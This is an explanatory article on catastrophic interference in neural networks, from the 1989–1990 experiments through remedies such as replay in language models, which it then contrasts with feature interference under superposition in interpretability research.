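# Catastrophic interference in neural networks and the later meaning of "interference" in interpretability

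## Catastrophic interference: the experiments of 1989 and 1990

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is a neural network's abrupt, near-total loss of earlier learning when it is trained on something new. Since 2022, researchers in interpretability (the study of what trained networks compute internally) have also used "interference" to mean a disturbance between features that share directions inside a network, a condition they call superposition. This second kind of interference happens without any learning.

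A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. For each input, every unit computes a value called its activation by multiplying the incoming activations by the weights on their connections, adding up the results and mapping the total into a fixed range, often 0 to 1. Activations change with every input, but the weights, which hold what the network has learned, change only during training.

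The networks in the experiments below all learned by backpropagation. The trainer presents an input, compares the network's output with the right answer, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each unit contributed to the error. Each weight then changes by a small amount:

Δw = η × δ × a

Here a is the activation of the sending unit, δ is the error signal at the receiving unit, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight therefore changes most when the unit feeding it is strongly active. The formula has no term for items the network learned earlier.

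These networks also used distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items. One network coded each digit with three neighbouring units out of twelve, so 1 and 2 shared two units and 1 and 3 shared one. This overlap lets the network apply what it has learned about one item to similar ones, but it also causes most of the interference.

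### A word from memory research

Psychologists had been studying interference for decades before anyone applied the word to a network. MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, credits the first definition of the relevant kind to Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker, who published their experiments in 1900. They had people study pairs of nonsense syllables. Some of these people then studied a second list, or described landscape paintings, while the rest had nothing to do before the test. The busy group remembered fewer of the original syllables. Müller and Pilzecker's name for this was *rückwirkende Hemmung*, "retroactive inhibition". Osgood changed it in 1946 to retroactive interference, because he wanted a word for the observed drop in performance that left open what process lay behind it. (Proactive interference runs the other way: old learning gets in the way of new.)

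How much people forgot depended a good deal on how similar the second task was to the first. In 1920 Robinson had people study four-digit numbers and then do one of five tasks, including multiplication and reading prose. Recall was much worse only for those whose second task was to study more four-digit numbers.

The A–B/A–C design uses the same cues twice, which is an extreme case of similarity. In the version that Barnes and Underwood published in 1959, people first learned to answer each of a list of nonsense syllables with a particular adjective, such as *dax* with *regal* (the A–B pairs). They then learned new adjectives for the same syllables (the A–C pairs). At intervals during this second stage, the experimenters asked for the old B answers as well, and found that people forgot them gradually. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland,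 McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reprints the curve, in which recall of the B words was still above 50% after performance on the C words had levelled off.

### McCloskey and Cohen's two experiments

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen put neural networks through the same kind of test in a 1989 book chapter, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. (Psychologists usually called models built from neural networks "connectionist".) Researchers normally trained such models by concurrent, or interleaved, training, in which all the items were in one pool from the start and the trainer drew from it at random. People seldom learn like that. A child is taught some sums earlier than others, so the child's training is at least partly sequential, and McCloskey and Cohen wanted to know whether a network could learn in sequence too.

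Their first experiment used single-digit addition. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), who rebuilt the network, describe its design in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits had 12 input units, and the other four input units coded the operation. Twelve output units coded the tens digit of the answer and the other twelve coded the ones digit, so the correct output for 1 + 3 was the pattern for 04.

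McCloskey and Cohen first trained this network on 17 "ones" facts, 1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9. They stopped when every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. Then they switched to 17 "twos" facts, 2 + 1 through 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 through 9 + 2, and kept testing the ones as they went. By Hetherington and Seidenberg's account, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after a single pass through the twos, and to 30% after the second. Within five passes the figure was down to 20%. Five more took it to 1%, and by the fifteenth the network could not produce one correct answer from the ones set. Even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets, suffered badly at the start of the twos. (The final zero presumably leaves those two out, since the network was relearning them.)

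The scoring was not especially strict, either. McCloskey and Cohen used a "best match" criterion: they compared the network's output with the patterns for all the possible answers and counted it as wrong only if it was closer to a wrong number than to the right one.

Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the result using the same settings, but removed the problems shared by the two sets, which left 16 in each. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones problems answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 (54%) after one pass through the twos problems, and to 2.8 (18%) after five. These percentages are close to the original figures.

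The second experiment copied Barnes and Underwood's design, which allows a direct comparison with people. One group of input units carried the A item, and another carried a "list context", an arbitrary pattern that indicated whether the B answer or the C answer was correct. Without the context, the task would have been impossible because the same input would have had two correct outputs. When both lists were mixed together in training, the network learned every pair, so a set of weights that handled both lists did exist.

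McClelland and colleagues reprint the network's curve beside the human one, and the difference is large. Trained on the two lists in sequence, the network lost virtually all of the A–B list before its score on the A–C list rose above 0%. For a while it could answer from neither list, which doesn't seem to have happened to anyone in Barnes and Underwood's experiment. Later in training, when McCloskey and Cohen tested the network for a B answer, its output tended to resemble the C answer instead.

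They tried to eliminate the effect by varying the number of hidden units and the learning rate, freezing some of the weights, and changing the output targets from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0 and 1. They also trained the network on the A–B list well past mastery, in case a better-learned list would survive longer. None of these changes reduced the forgetting satisfactorily. Hetherington and Seidenberg also tested networks with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units and got essentially the same result each time.

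Researchers expected some interference. If new training alters the weights that old answers depend on, the old answers will change at least a little, and human memory also shows interference. McCloskey and Cohen therefore distinguished the mere occurrence of interference from catastrophic interference. They complained that other modellers knew interference occurred but wrote as if it were "mild and/or readily avoided". Concurrent training had probably helped to hide how severe it could be, since a network that keeps seeing its old items has little chance to lose them.

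Catastrophic interference is now also commonly called "catastrophic forgetting." *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024), which extends the A–B/A–C design to data that vary between arbitrary pairs and general rules, uses that name and credits it to McCloskey and Cohen. The weakness has persisted beyond the small networks of the 1980s. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of research on teaching networks one task after another, describes modern deep networks as almost completely unable to learn this way.

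### Ratcliff's recognition tests

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the problem independently, using a different kind of task. In a recognition test, people study a list of items one at a time and then judge whether each test item was on the list. They don't have to recall an answer, so one might expect the task to be easier for a network. People do seem to suffer less interference in recognition than in recall. MacLeod describes experiments from 1914 in which Heine found robust retroactive interference when the final test was recall and none when it was recognition.

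Ratcliff used encoder networks, which are trained to reproduce each input at the output. An encoder has as many output units as input units but fewer hidden units in between, so it cannot pass each value through on a separate hidden unit. To test recognition, the experimenter presents an item and measures how well the output matches it. A close match counts as evidence that the item was studied earlier. Ratcliff insisted that training should follow the human procedure, so if a person sees a list once, the network should also get the items one after another, with no return to earlier ones.

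The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and a single learning trial on new material was enough to cause significant forgetting. Larger networks did somewhat better when Ratcliff taught items in groups instead of singly, but the losses were still large.

The second failure, distinct from forgetting, concerned discrimination, the ability to tell studied items from new ones. Psychologists measure it with d′ ("d prime"), the gap between the average responses to old and new items, divided by the spread of the responses. In people, d′ grows with study time, but in Ratcliff's networks it either fell with more learning or went up and down. Part of the explanation may be that an encoder can learn to reproduce nearly anything it receives, so a close match between input and output no longer shows that the item is familiar.

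Ratcliff tried extra hidden units, a network that started with some memories already in place, a version with context patterns, and response units meant to distinguish old items from new ones. The response units activated for old and new items alike. Ratcliff concluded that none of the variants solved the problems.

The forgetting Ratcliff found seems to have depended partly on his settings. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, trained an encoder with 32 input, 16 hidden and 32 output units on 15 random patterns, one after another, and found much less forgetting than in Ratcliff's first experiment, even with ordinary backpropagation. Kortge suggested two likely reasons. Ratcliff's activations ran from 0 to 1 instead of from −0.5 to 0.5, which makes any two patterns more alike on average, and his starting weights were smaller.

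But random patterns are an easy case. Kortge also tested items that resembled one another, which he made by taking a single prototype and flipping each of its elements with probability 0.25. Forgetting under ordinary backpropagation was pronounced, and if anything worse in a network four times as wide. Kortge blamed the learning rule and proposed a different one. His results mostly support Ratcliff about backpropagation itself, since better settings reduce forgetting for unrelated items but do little for related ones.

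### Whether the old learning was really gone

Both of the original studies measured forgetting by the network's answers. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who founded the experimental study of memory in the 1880s, had used another measure called savings, which is how much less time it takes to relearn something than it took to learn it the first time. A person who can recall nothing of a list may still relearn it quickly, which means that some memory of it remained.

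Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this to the addition network. They trained it on the ones for 40 passes and then on the twos for another 40, after which it got 12.5% of the ones right. Then they retrained it on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the "threes". It got 86.3% of the ones right after three passes and 97.5% after five.

Over the first five passes, the network did about as well on the threes, which were new to it, as on the ones. Most of the early speed in relearning the ones therefore cannot come from a surviving memory of them. More likely, a network that has already learned two sets of sums is quick to learn a third. The savings appear across the first 25 passes, when the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network that learned both sets from scratch showed no such difference, which rules out the possibility that the ones are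 just easier. Some trace of the ones had therefore survived, though a smaller one than the jump from 12.5% to 97.5% suggests.

Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham (1993), in *Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a bigger effect on an expanded version of Ratcliff's first experiment. Judged by the number of passes needed to relearn a set of patterns, backpropagation had kept at least 80% of what it originally learned. This measure, known as savings, caught on. All the contributors to an early workshop on the problem used it, according to the workshop's report, which shares its main title with McCloskey and Cohen's chapter. Later work found cases in which quick retraining failed to bring the old items back, so the result does not always hold. Researchers began reporting both savings and the score on the old items, which is sensible because a network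 that scores zero can no longer produce the answers, but its weights may still hold something useful about them.

Hetherington and Seidenberg had a second objection, which I find the stronger of the two

Hetherington and Seidenberg objected to the training itself, arguing that McCloskey and Cohen had replaced one unrealistic schedule with another. Children keep practising the ones after they start on the twos, because their exercise sheets mix old and new problems. So Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a network in five stages of ten passes each, phasing in new sets of problems and phasing out old sets. The fifth stage contained no ones. Thirty-five passes after the network had last trained on the ones, and after 2,730 trials on other problems, it still got 91% of the ones right.

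This shows that strict blocking did much of the damage in the addition experiment. A gentler schedule does not resolve the problem Ratcliff found, as Hetherington and Seidenberg acknowledged, because a recognition experiment presents its items in strict sequence and people can still do the task. The gentler schedule also works only if the trainer still has the old problems to mix in. Ratcliff had similarly said that the trouble arises in tasks where the information to be learned is not all available during learning.

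## Why shared representations make a network forget

Mixing the old ones problems with the new twos problems preserved what the addition network had learned about the ones, while training on the twos alone erased it. A single output unit is enough to show why.

### One unit, two patterns

Take a linear unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs without mapping it into a fixed range. If the inputs form a list of numbers, or vector, *x*, and the weights form another, *w*, this sum is the dot product *w*·*x*: the products of matching entries, added up. If the target is *t*, the error is *e* = *t* − *w*·*x*, and the weight change from the previous section becomes

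Δ*w* = η × *e* × *x*

Now train the unit on a pattern *b* and look at its output for some other pattern *a*. The weights have moved by η × *e*_b × *b*, so the output for *a* has moved by

η × *e*_b × (*a*·*b*)

*Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on "parallel distributed processing" (an older name for this kind of modelling), gives the same derivation. Learning *b* changes the unit's response to *a* by an amount that depends on the unit's error on *b* and on the dot product *a*·*b*, which measures how much the two patterns overlap. The formula doesn't include the target for *a*, so the change may make the response to *a* better or worse.

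For example, let *a* = (1, 1, 0) have target 1 and *b* = (0, 1, 1) have target 0. They share the middle input, so *a*·*b* = 1. Start with all weights at zero, train on *a* until its output is exactly right, then do the same for *b*, and keep alternating:

| Step | Weights | Output for *a* | Output for *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Learn *a* | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 | 1/2 |
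| Learn *b* | (1/2, 1/4, −1/4) | 3/4 | 0 |
| Learn *a* again | (5/8, 3/8, −1/4) | 1 | 1/8 |
| Learn *b* again | (5/8, 5/16, −5/16) | 15/16 | 0 |
| Limit | (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 | 0 |

After learning *a*, the unit outputs 1/2 for *b* before any training on *b*, because the two patterns share an input. This would help if the correct output for *b* were 1. But the correct output is 0, so training on *b* lowers the shared weight, and the output for *a* falls from 1 to 0.75.

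Each further round cuts the error on *a* to a quarter of its previous value, and the weights approach (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which fits both patterns exactly. The unit therefore always had the capacity to fit both, as McCloskey and Cohen's network did for its two lists, and the order of training caused the forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* makes the same point about deep networks.

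Losing a quarter of the output is a modest loss, but the loss grows quickly with overlap. When *a* has target 1 and *b* has target 0, learning *b* lowers the output for *a* by cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two patterns. Here the angle is 60°, which gives 1/4. If each pattern instead had ten active inputs and shared nine of them with the other, the loss would be 0.81, and the output for *a* would drop to 0.19. The A–B/A–C task comes close to this because of its shared cues.

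Two patterns are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, and training on one then leaves the output for the other unchanged. Patterns with no active input in common are orthogonal. So are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which use all the same inputs, because their positive and negative products cancel. With inputs of 0 and 1, no product is negative, so this cancellation can't happen. That helps explain why Kortge saw less forgetting with activations centred on zero, and why Lewandowsky, according to the workshop report *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, reduced interference by recoding 0/1 inputs as −1/1.

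*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of example to whole tasks. Many weight vectors fit any one task, and training moves the weights to the nearest one. Learning a task is therefore a projection, the same operation as a step of the Kaczmarz method, which solves a system of equations by satisfying them one at a time. Alternating between two tasks moves the weights towards the smallest vector that fits both, which in the example is (2/3, 1/3, −1/3).

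Evron and colleagues also found that, after a single pass through two tasks, intermediate angles cause the most forgetting. Under the cos²θ rule, the most similar patterns suffer most. The results differ because similar inputs cause a lot of forgetting only when their targets disagree, and Evron and colleagues assume that fairly small weights can fit both tasks. This assumption excludes nearly identical inputs with very different targets, which only large weights can separate.

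### Interference between gradients

A network with hidden layers isn't linear, so the dot product of two inputs no longer settles the matter. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, gave a more general definition. The loss, *L*, measures the network's error on an example. The gradient, *g*, lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and a training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. A step on example *i* therefore changes the loss on example *j* by roughly

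Δ*L*_j ≈ −η × (*g*_i · *g*_j)

If the dot product is positive, learning *i* also improves *j*, which Riemer and colleagues call transfer. If it is negative, learning *i* makes *j* worse, which is interference. The relation is symmetric, so if learning *i* interferes with *j*, learning *j* also interferes with *i*.

For the linear unit, taking the loss as half the squared error, the dot product of the gradients works out as

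*g*_a · *g*_b = *e*_a × *e*_b × (*a*·*b*)

When two patterns have a positive overlap, training a unit on one improves its output for the other if its errors on both are in the same direction, and interferes with that output if the errors are in opposite directions.

However, the definition can mislead when applied just as the first task ends. A unit that fits *a* perfectly has no error on it, so *g*_a is zero, and so is its dot product with any other gradient. By the definition there is no interference, even though training on *b* damaged *a* in the table above.

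The harm comes from the second-order term, which the approximation leaves out. For the linear unit, the loss on *a* after one step on *b* is

½ × η² × *e*_b² × (*a*·*b*)²

With a small learning rate this is tiny, but it is never negative: at a perfect fit, a change in the output can only make things worse. The first step also leaves a small error on *a*, opposite in sign to the error on *b*. From the second step on, the gradients do have a negative dot product, and the ordinary first-order interference takes over. By the time the unit has learned *b*, the loss on *a* has reached ½ × (1/4)², or 1/32. (Real networks seldom fit their data perfectly. McCloskey and Cohen's stopping rule left small errors, so the old gradients would have been small, but not zero.)

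A similar problem limits predictions about language models. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which means they trained finished models further on new data. For each fact a model was supposed to keep, they tracked the margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. They used a first-order model to predict how small weight changes would affect these margins, and its predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.974 or better. Even so, five predictions of forgetting built on it failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to validate the first-order model. Margins are not loss gradients, so this doesn't test the definition above, but it shows that an approximation can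 be accurate for small weight changes and still fail to predict forgetting over a whole training run.

### French's account of overlap

In a network with a hidden layer, the output weights receive the hidden activations instead of the raw input. For those weights, interference depends on how much the hidden patterns overlap, and the network forms these patterns as it learns. Two inputs that look quite different can produce similar hidden patterns.

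French argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991) that catastrophic forgetting is "a direct consequence of the overlap" of a network's distributed representations. He measured the overlap of two hidden patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging the results. For example, the overlap of (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

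He pointed to existing systems with low overlap and little forgetting. One was Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory, which stores each item in about 1,000 of a million locations. New items barely disturb old ones until the memory begins to fill up, at somewhat fewer than 100,000 items.

To get a similar effect in an ordinary backpropagation network, French added a step called activation sharpening. When an input arrives, the procedure finds the *k* most active hidden units and raises their activations slightly, while lowering all the others:

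new = old + α × (1 − old) for the *k* most active units

new = old − α × old for the rest

With α = 0.2, an activation of 0.6 rises to 0.68 if the unit is one of the few chosen, and falls to 0.48 if it isn't. The procedure then treats the difference between the old and new activations as an error, adjusts the weights from the input to the hidden layer to reduce it, and runs ordinary backpropagation. After many repetitions, each item strongly activates only a few hidden units. A weight changes in proportion to the activation of the unit feeding it, so learning a new item then barely changes most of the output weights.

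French tested this on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. He taught it eleven associations, then a twelfth, and measured how long it took to relearn one of the original eleven. Standard backpropagation needed 330 cycles on average over twenty runs. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81 cycles, and sharpening two cut it to 53. Sharpening three raised it to 175, and with four or five the network did no better than the standard one. The overlap between the hidden patterns fell and rose in broadly the same way.

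Sharpening two units worked best, which fits French's suggested rule of thumb that the number of sharpened units should be just large enough to give every item its own combination. With eight hidden units, there are only eight ways to choose one unit, too few for eleven items, but 28 ways to choose two.

This is decent evidence that overlap matters, though it comes from a very small network and relies only on relearning time. Overlap is only part of the cause. In the formula for the linear unit, the disturbance is the overlap multiplied by the error on the new item. According to the workshop report, French later likewise described forgetting as worst when high overlap in the hidden layer combines with a large output error. The same report says that sharpening did not work for large data sets because it left too few distinct hidden patterns for all the items.

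### What the network loses with less overlap

The entries in a look-up table don't overlap, so new ones never disturb old ones, but the table has no output for an input it doesn't contain. French used this example to argue that forgetting and generalisation come from the same source, and that "you can't have it both ways". McClelland and colleagues agreed, since a network can apply what it has learned about one thing to another only if the patterns for the two overlap.

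The trade-off may not be as strict as this suggests. Lewandowsky told the workshop that methods such as sharpening could reduce interference considerably without hurting generalisation, though he found that generalisation did suffer in models that make each hidden unit respond to a narrower range of inputs. French had expected sharpening to hurt generalisation but hadn't yet measured by how much.

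McClelland and colleagues showed both the benefit and the harm of overlapping representations in one network, which they took from earlier work by David Rumelhart. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin can", the network had to activate every correct completion, in this case *grow*, *move* and *fly*. After 500 passes through a set of facts about plants and animals, similar concepts had similar hidden patterns. The patterns for the two birds were close together, those for the fish were somewhat further away, and those for the trees and flowers were further still. The experimenters then added the sparrow and trained the network only on what kind of thing it is, mixing this in with the old facts. The network also gave correct answers about what a sparrow can do and what it has, wherever the answer was the same for the birds it had already learned.

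The penguin is harder, because it is a bird that swims and cannot fly. In focused learning, the experimenters presented only the new penguin facts, over and over. The network learned them quickly, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about the other birds became much worse, while its answers about fish improved slightly because fish can do the same things as penguins. The improvement is a small case of transfer in the sense of Riemer and colleagues.

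In interleaved learning, McClelland and colleagues added the penguin to the full set of facts and continued training at the same learning rate. The network learned more slowly, even per presentation of the penguin, but it eventually learned the new facts with only a slight disturbance to the old ones. Whenever training on the penguin moved a shared weight too far, training on the robin or the canary soon moved it back, as the alternating steps did in the two-pattern example. The hidden patterns still overlapped, so the network kept its ability to generalise. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain gets the same benefit because the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly.

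### Pretraining, and language models today

A network that already knows a lot about a domain is less vulnerable to catastrophic interference. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that the interference disappears if the network first trains on a large sample of the kind of items it will later learn in sequence. According to the workshop report, Hetherington attributes this to earlier knowledge leading the network to encode new items more orthogonally. The size of the error probably matters too. A new item that follows familiar regularities produces a small error from the start, so the weights need to change less. Arbitrary pairs like those in the A–B/A–C task offer neither advantage because they have no regularities to learn beforehand.

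Language models are an extreme case of pretraining, so on this account they should forget less than the networks of 1989 did. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) probably provide the best survey of this in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared open models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 before and after further training, in almost 30 combinations and on 12 public benchmarks. An average score can hide forgetting, because newly learned answers make up for lost ones. They therefore counted the questions that a model got right before the training and wrong after it, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses.

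Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused more forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge than on other questions, and larger models tended to forget less. The main exception was a family of models trained narrowly on reasoning about code, which forgot a lot in every comparison. Some of their apparent loss came from the format of their answers rather than lost knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues read the answers, they found models giving a number where the test required a letter, or putting the answer inside Python code.

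Networks trained strictly on one task after another still forget the earlier tasks. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time. They prevented this with replay, the modern name for mixing old material into training. Before each new task, the model generated examples of the tasks it already knew, and training on these alongside the new examples eliminated the forgetting. The method also worked on a released model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Penalizing any change in the model's predictions for its own generated text removed almost all the forgetting. This answers much of the earlier objection that interleaving requires keeping the old data.

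Other remedies act on different parts of the mechanism. Besides replay, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* lists limiting changes to weights important for old tasks, preserving the old outputs, changing the optimisation procedure, using different parts of the network for different tasks, and, for classification, learning a separate template for each class. Averaging the weights of the old and new models takes less computation, but Harmon and colleagues found that it did not reliably help. According to Marek and colleagues, a lower learning rate reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more training steps.

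Replay also has a limit, because it can work only if some set of weights fits both the old and the new material. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text, far more than usual for its size, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. However strongly they penalised changes to its old predictions, the model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A similar model with much less prior training had spare capacity and learned Spanish without losing English.

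## Interference between features, and how it differs from forgetting

The forgetting described so far came from training, whereas the newer kind of interference arises while a network with fixed weights processes a single input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account, based on networks small enough to check by hand.

### Features and superposition

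A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a piece of text being Python code or a word referring to a particular famous person. The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and worked mainly with one in which a feature is any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit.

Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space. A layer with *m* units has *m* activations, which are the coordinates of a point in *m*-dimensional space. If feature *i* has direction W_i and strength x_i, the layer's activations are the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … over all the features. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. When all the directions are at right angles to each other, the other features add nothing to this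 reading.

A space of *m* dimensions has room for at most *m* directions at right angles to each other. A network that represents more than *m* features in that space is in superposition, and some of the feature directions must overlap. Feature interference occurs when the reading for one feature picks up part of another active feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

The overlaps can be small if there are many dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Language models probably depend on this. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of a model with 768 dimensions to represent a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Such a model almost has to use superposition.

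### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues' model compresses *n* features into *m* dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, each column of W is one feature's direction, and h holds the *m* activations. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each direction in turn. The bias, b, adds a fixed number to each reading, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero. For feature *i*, this comes to

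x′_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i), summing over all *j* ≠ *i*

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from the others. Elhage and colleagues used Σ (Ŵ_i·W_j)², again over all *j* ≠ *i*, to measure how far feature *i* shares its direction. Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The measure is 0 if every other feature's direction is at right angles to W_i. A value of 1 or more means some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as feature *i* itself.

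Training minimises the squared error, weighting each feature by its importance, I. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two parts:

L ~ Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (W_i·W_j)²

Elhage and colleagues call the first part feature benefit, because it shrinks as the network represents more features. They call the second part, a sum over all pairs of different features, interference. With five equally important features and two dimensions, a network that represents two features at right angles and ignores the rest has a first part of 3 and a second part of 0. If it instead gives all five features evenly spaced directions of length 1, the first part falls to 0 but the second rises to 7.5, so a linear model gains nothing from superposition.

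The ReLU changes this by removing any interference that pushes a reading below zero. Axel Sorensen's *Toy Models of Superposition: Simplified by Hand* works through a case with two features in opposite directions. If only one is on, at strength 0.9, the raw readings are 0.9 and −0.9, and the ReLU turns the second into the correct value, 0. But if both are on, at 0.8 and 0.6, they nearly cancel, leaving raw readings of 0.2 and −0.2. The ReLU turns the second into 0, so the first feature looks faint and the second looks absent.

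### Five features in two dimensions

Interference that raises a reading is harder to remove. When Elhage and colleagues trained their model on five equally important features, each present in 5% of inputs, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features two steps apart. The overlap measure is 1.5 for every feature.

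The table shows the readings when one or two features are fully on, before and after a bias of −0.309 and the ReLU.

| Feature | Raw, 1 on | Final, 1 on | Raw, 1 and 3 on | Final, 1 and 3 on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

With only feature 1 on, the bias and the ReLU remove all the interference. The bias also lowers feature 1's own reading to 0.691, but longer directions can make up for that. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature at full strength reads exactly 1 and the other four read 0. A weaker feature still reads too low, because the bias subtracts the same amount whatever the feature's strength. The trained models used a slightly negative bias and adjusted the lengths of the directions to compensate.

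When features 1 and 3 are on, the method recovers only feature 2, which is absent. The directions of features 1 and 3 point mostly away from each other, so each has a readout of only 0.191. Feature 2's direction lies between them, and its readout is 0.618. The bias and the ReLU then reduce the readouts of features 1 and 3 to zero but leave feature 2's positive.

Neighbouring features can be on together without this problem. If features 1 and 2 are on, both have a raw reading of 1.309, which the bias lowers to 1, and the other three read 0. So it matters which features tend to occur together. When Elhage and colleagues trained models on features that always appeared together, the features' directions ended up at right angles, or side by side if there was no room for right angles. Features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions.

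Five of the ten possible pairs in the pentagon fail, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if pairs are rare. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that exactly one is present is 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴. For small *p* this is roughly proportional to *p*, but the chance of two or more is roughly proportional to *p*²:

| Each feature present in | Exactly one present | Two or more present |
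| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of inputs | 16% | 81% |
| 5% of inputs | 20% | 2.3% |
| 1% of inputs | 4.8% | 0.1% |

This is why superposition is more useful when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the five features. When all the features were always present, the model represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

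The remaining interference can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Elhage and colleagues found that their models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. An attacker can distort the reading of one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. The researchers hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from this.

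### The two senses compared

In both kinds of interference, the size of the disturbance depends on a dot product. For the linear unit in the previous section, learning pattern *b* changed the output for *a* by η × *e*_b × (*a*·*b*). In the toy model, feature *j* changes the raw reading for feature *i* by x_j × (W_i·W_j). The change from learning stays in the weights and affects later inputs, whereas the change from an active feature lasts only while that feature is active.

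| | Catastrophic interference | Feature interference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it happens | During training, as the weights change | While the network processes one input, with fixed weights |
| What disturbs what | Learning new items disturbs the answers to old ones | Active features disturb the readings of other features |
| What is lost | Earlier learning | Accuracy on the present input |
| Whether it is reversible | Only by retraining or by restoring the old weights | It ends with the input, but returns whenever the same features collide |
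| What reduces it | Mixing in old material, and less overlap between items | Sparser features, more dimensions, and directions closer to right angles |

Researchers in both fields recommend sparsity, but they mean different things by it. French used the word to mean that each item activates only a few hidden units. Elhage and colleagues use it mainly for a property of the data, how rarely each feature occurs. When features occur more rarely, any particular collision is less likely, but the network also puts more features into superposition.

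A network can avoid feature interference altogether, but doing so can make it perform worse. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss, because the network then represents fewer features. Elhage and colleagues point out that even a network with unlimited data may still do best with some superposition, and so with some interference. Forgetting differs in this respect, since McCloskey and Cohen's network gained nothing by forgetting its first list.

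### Telling them apart in practice

The pentagon model shows feature interference without forgetting. With its weights frozen, the model gives the wrong output when features 1 and 3 are both on. When only feature 1 is on, the output is correct again without retraining.

The two-pattern linear unit, by contrast, forgets without superposition. If its three inputs stand for *triangle*, *red* and *square*, then pattern *a*, (1, 1, 0), is a red triangle and pattern *b*, (0, 1, 1), is a red square. The unit has three features in three dimensions, all at right angles, so no feature disturbs the reading of another. Learning about the red square still damaged the answer for the red triangle, because the two patterns overlap in *red*.

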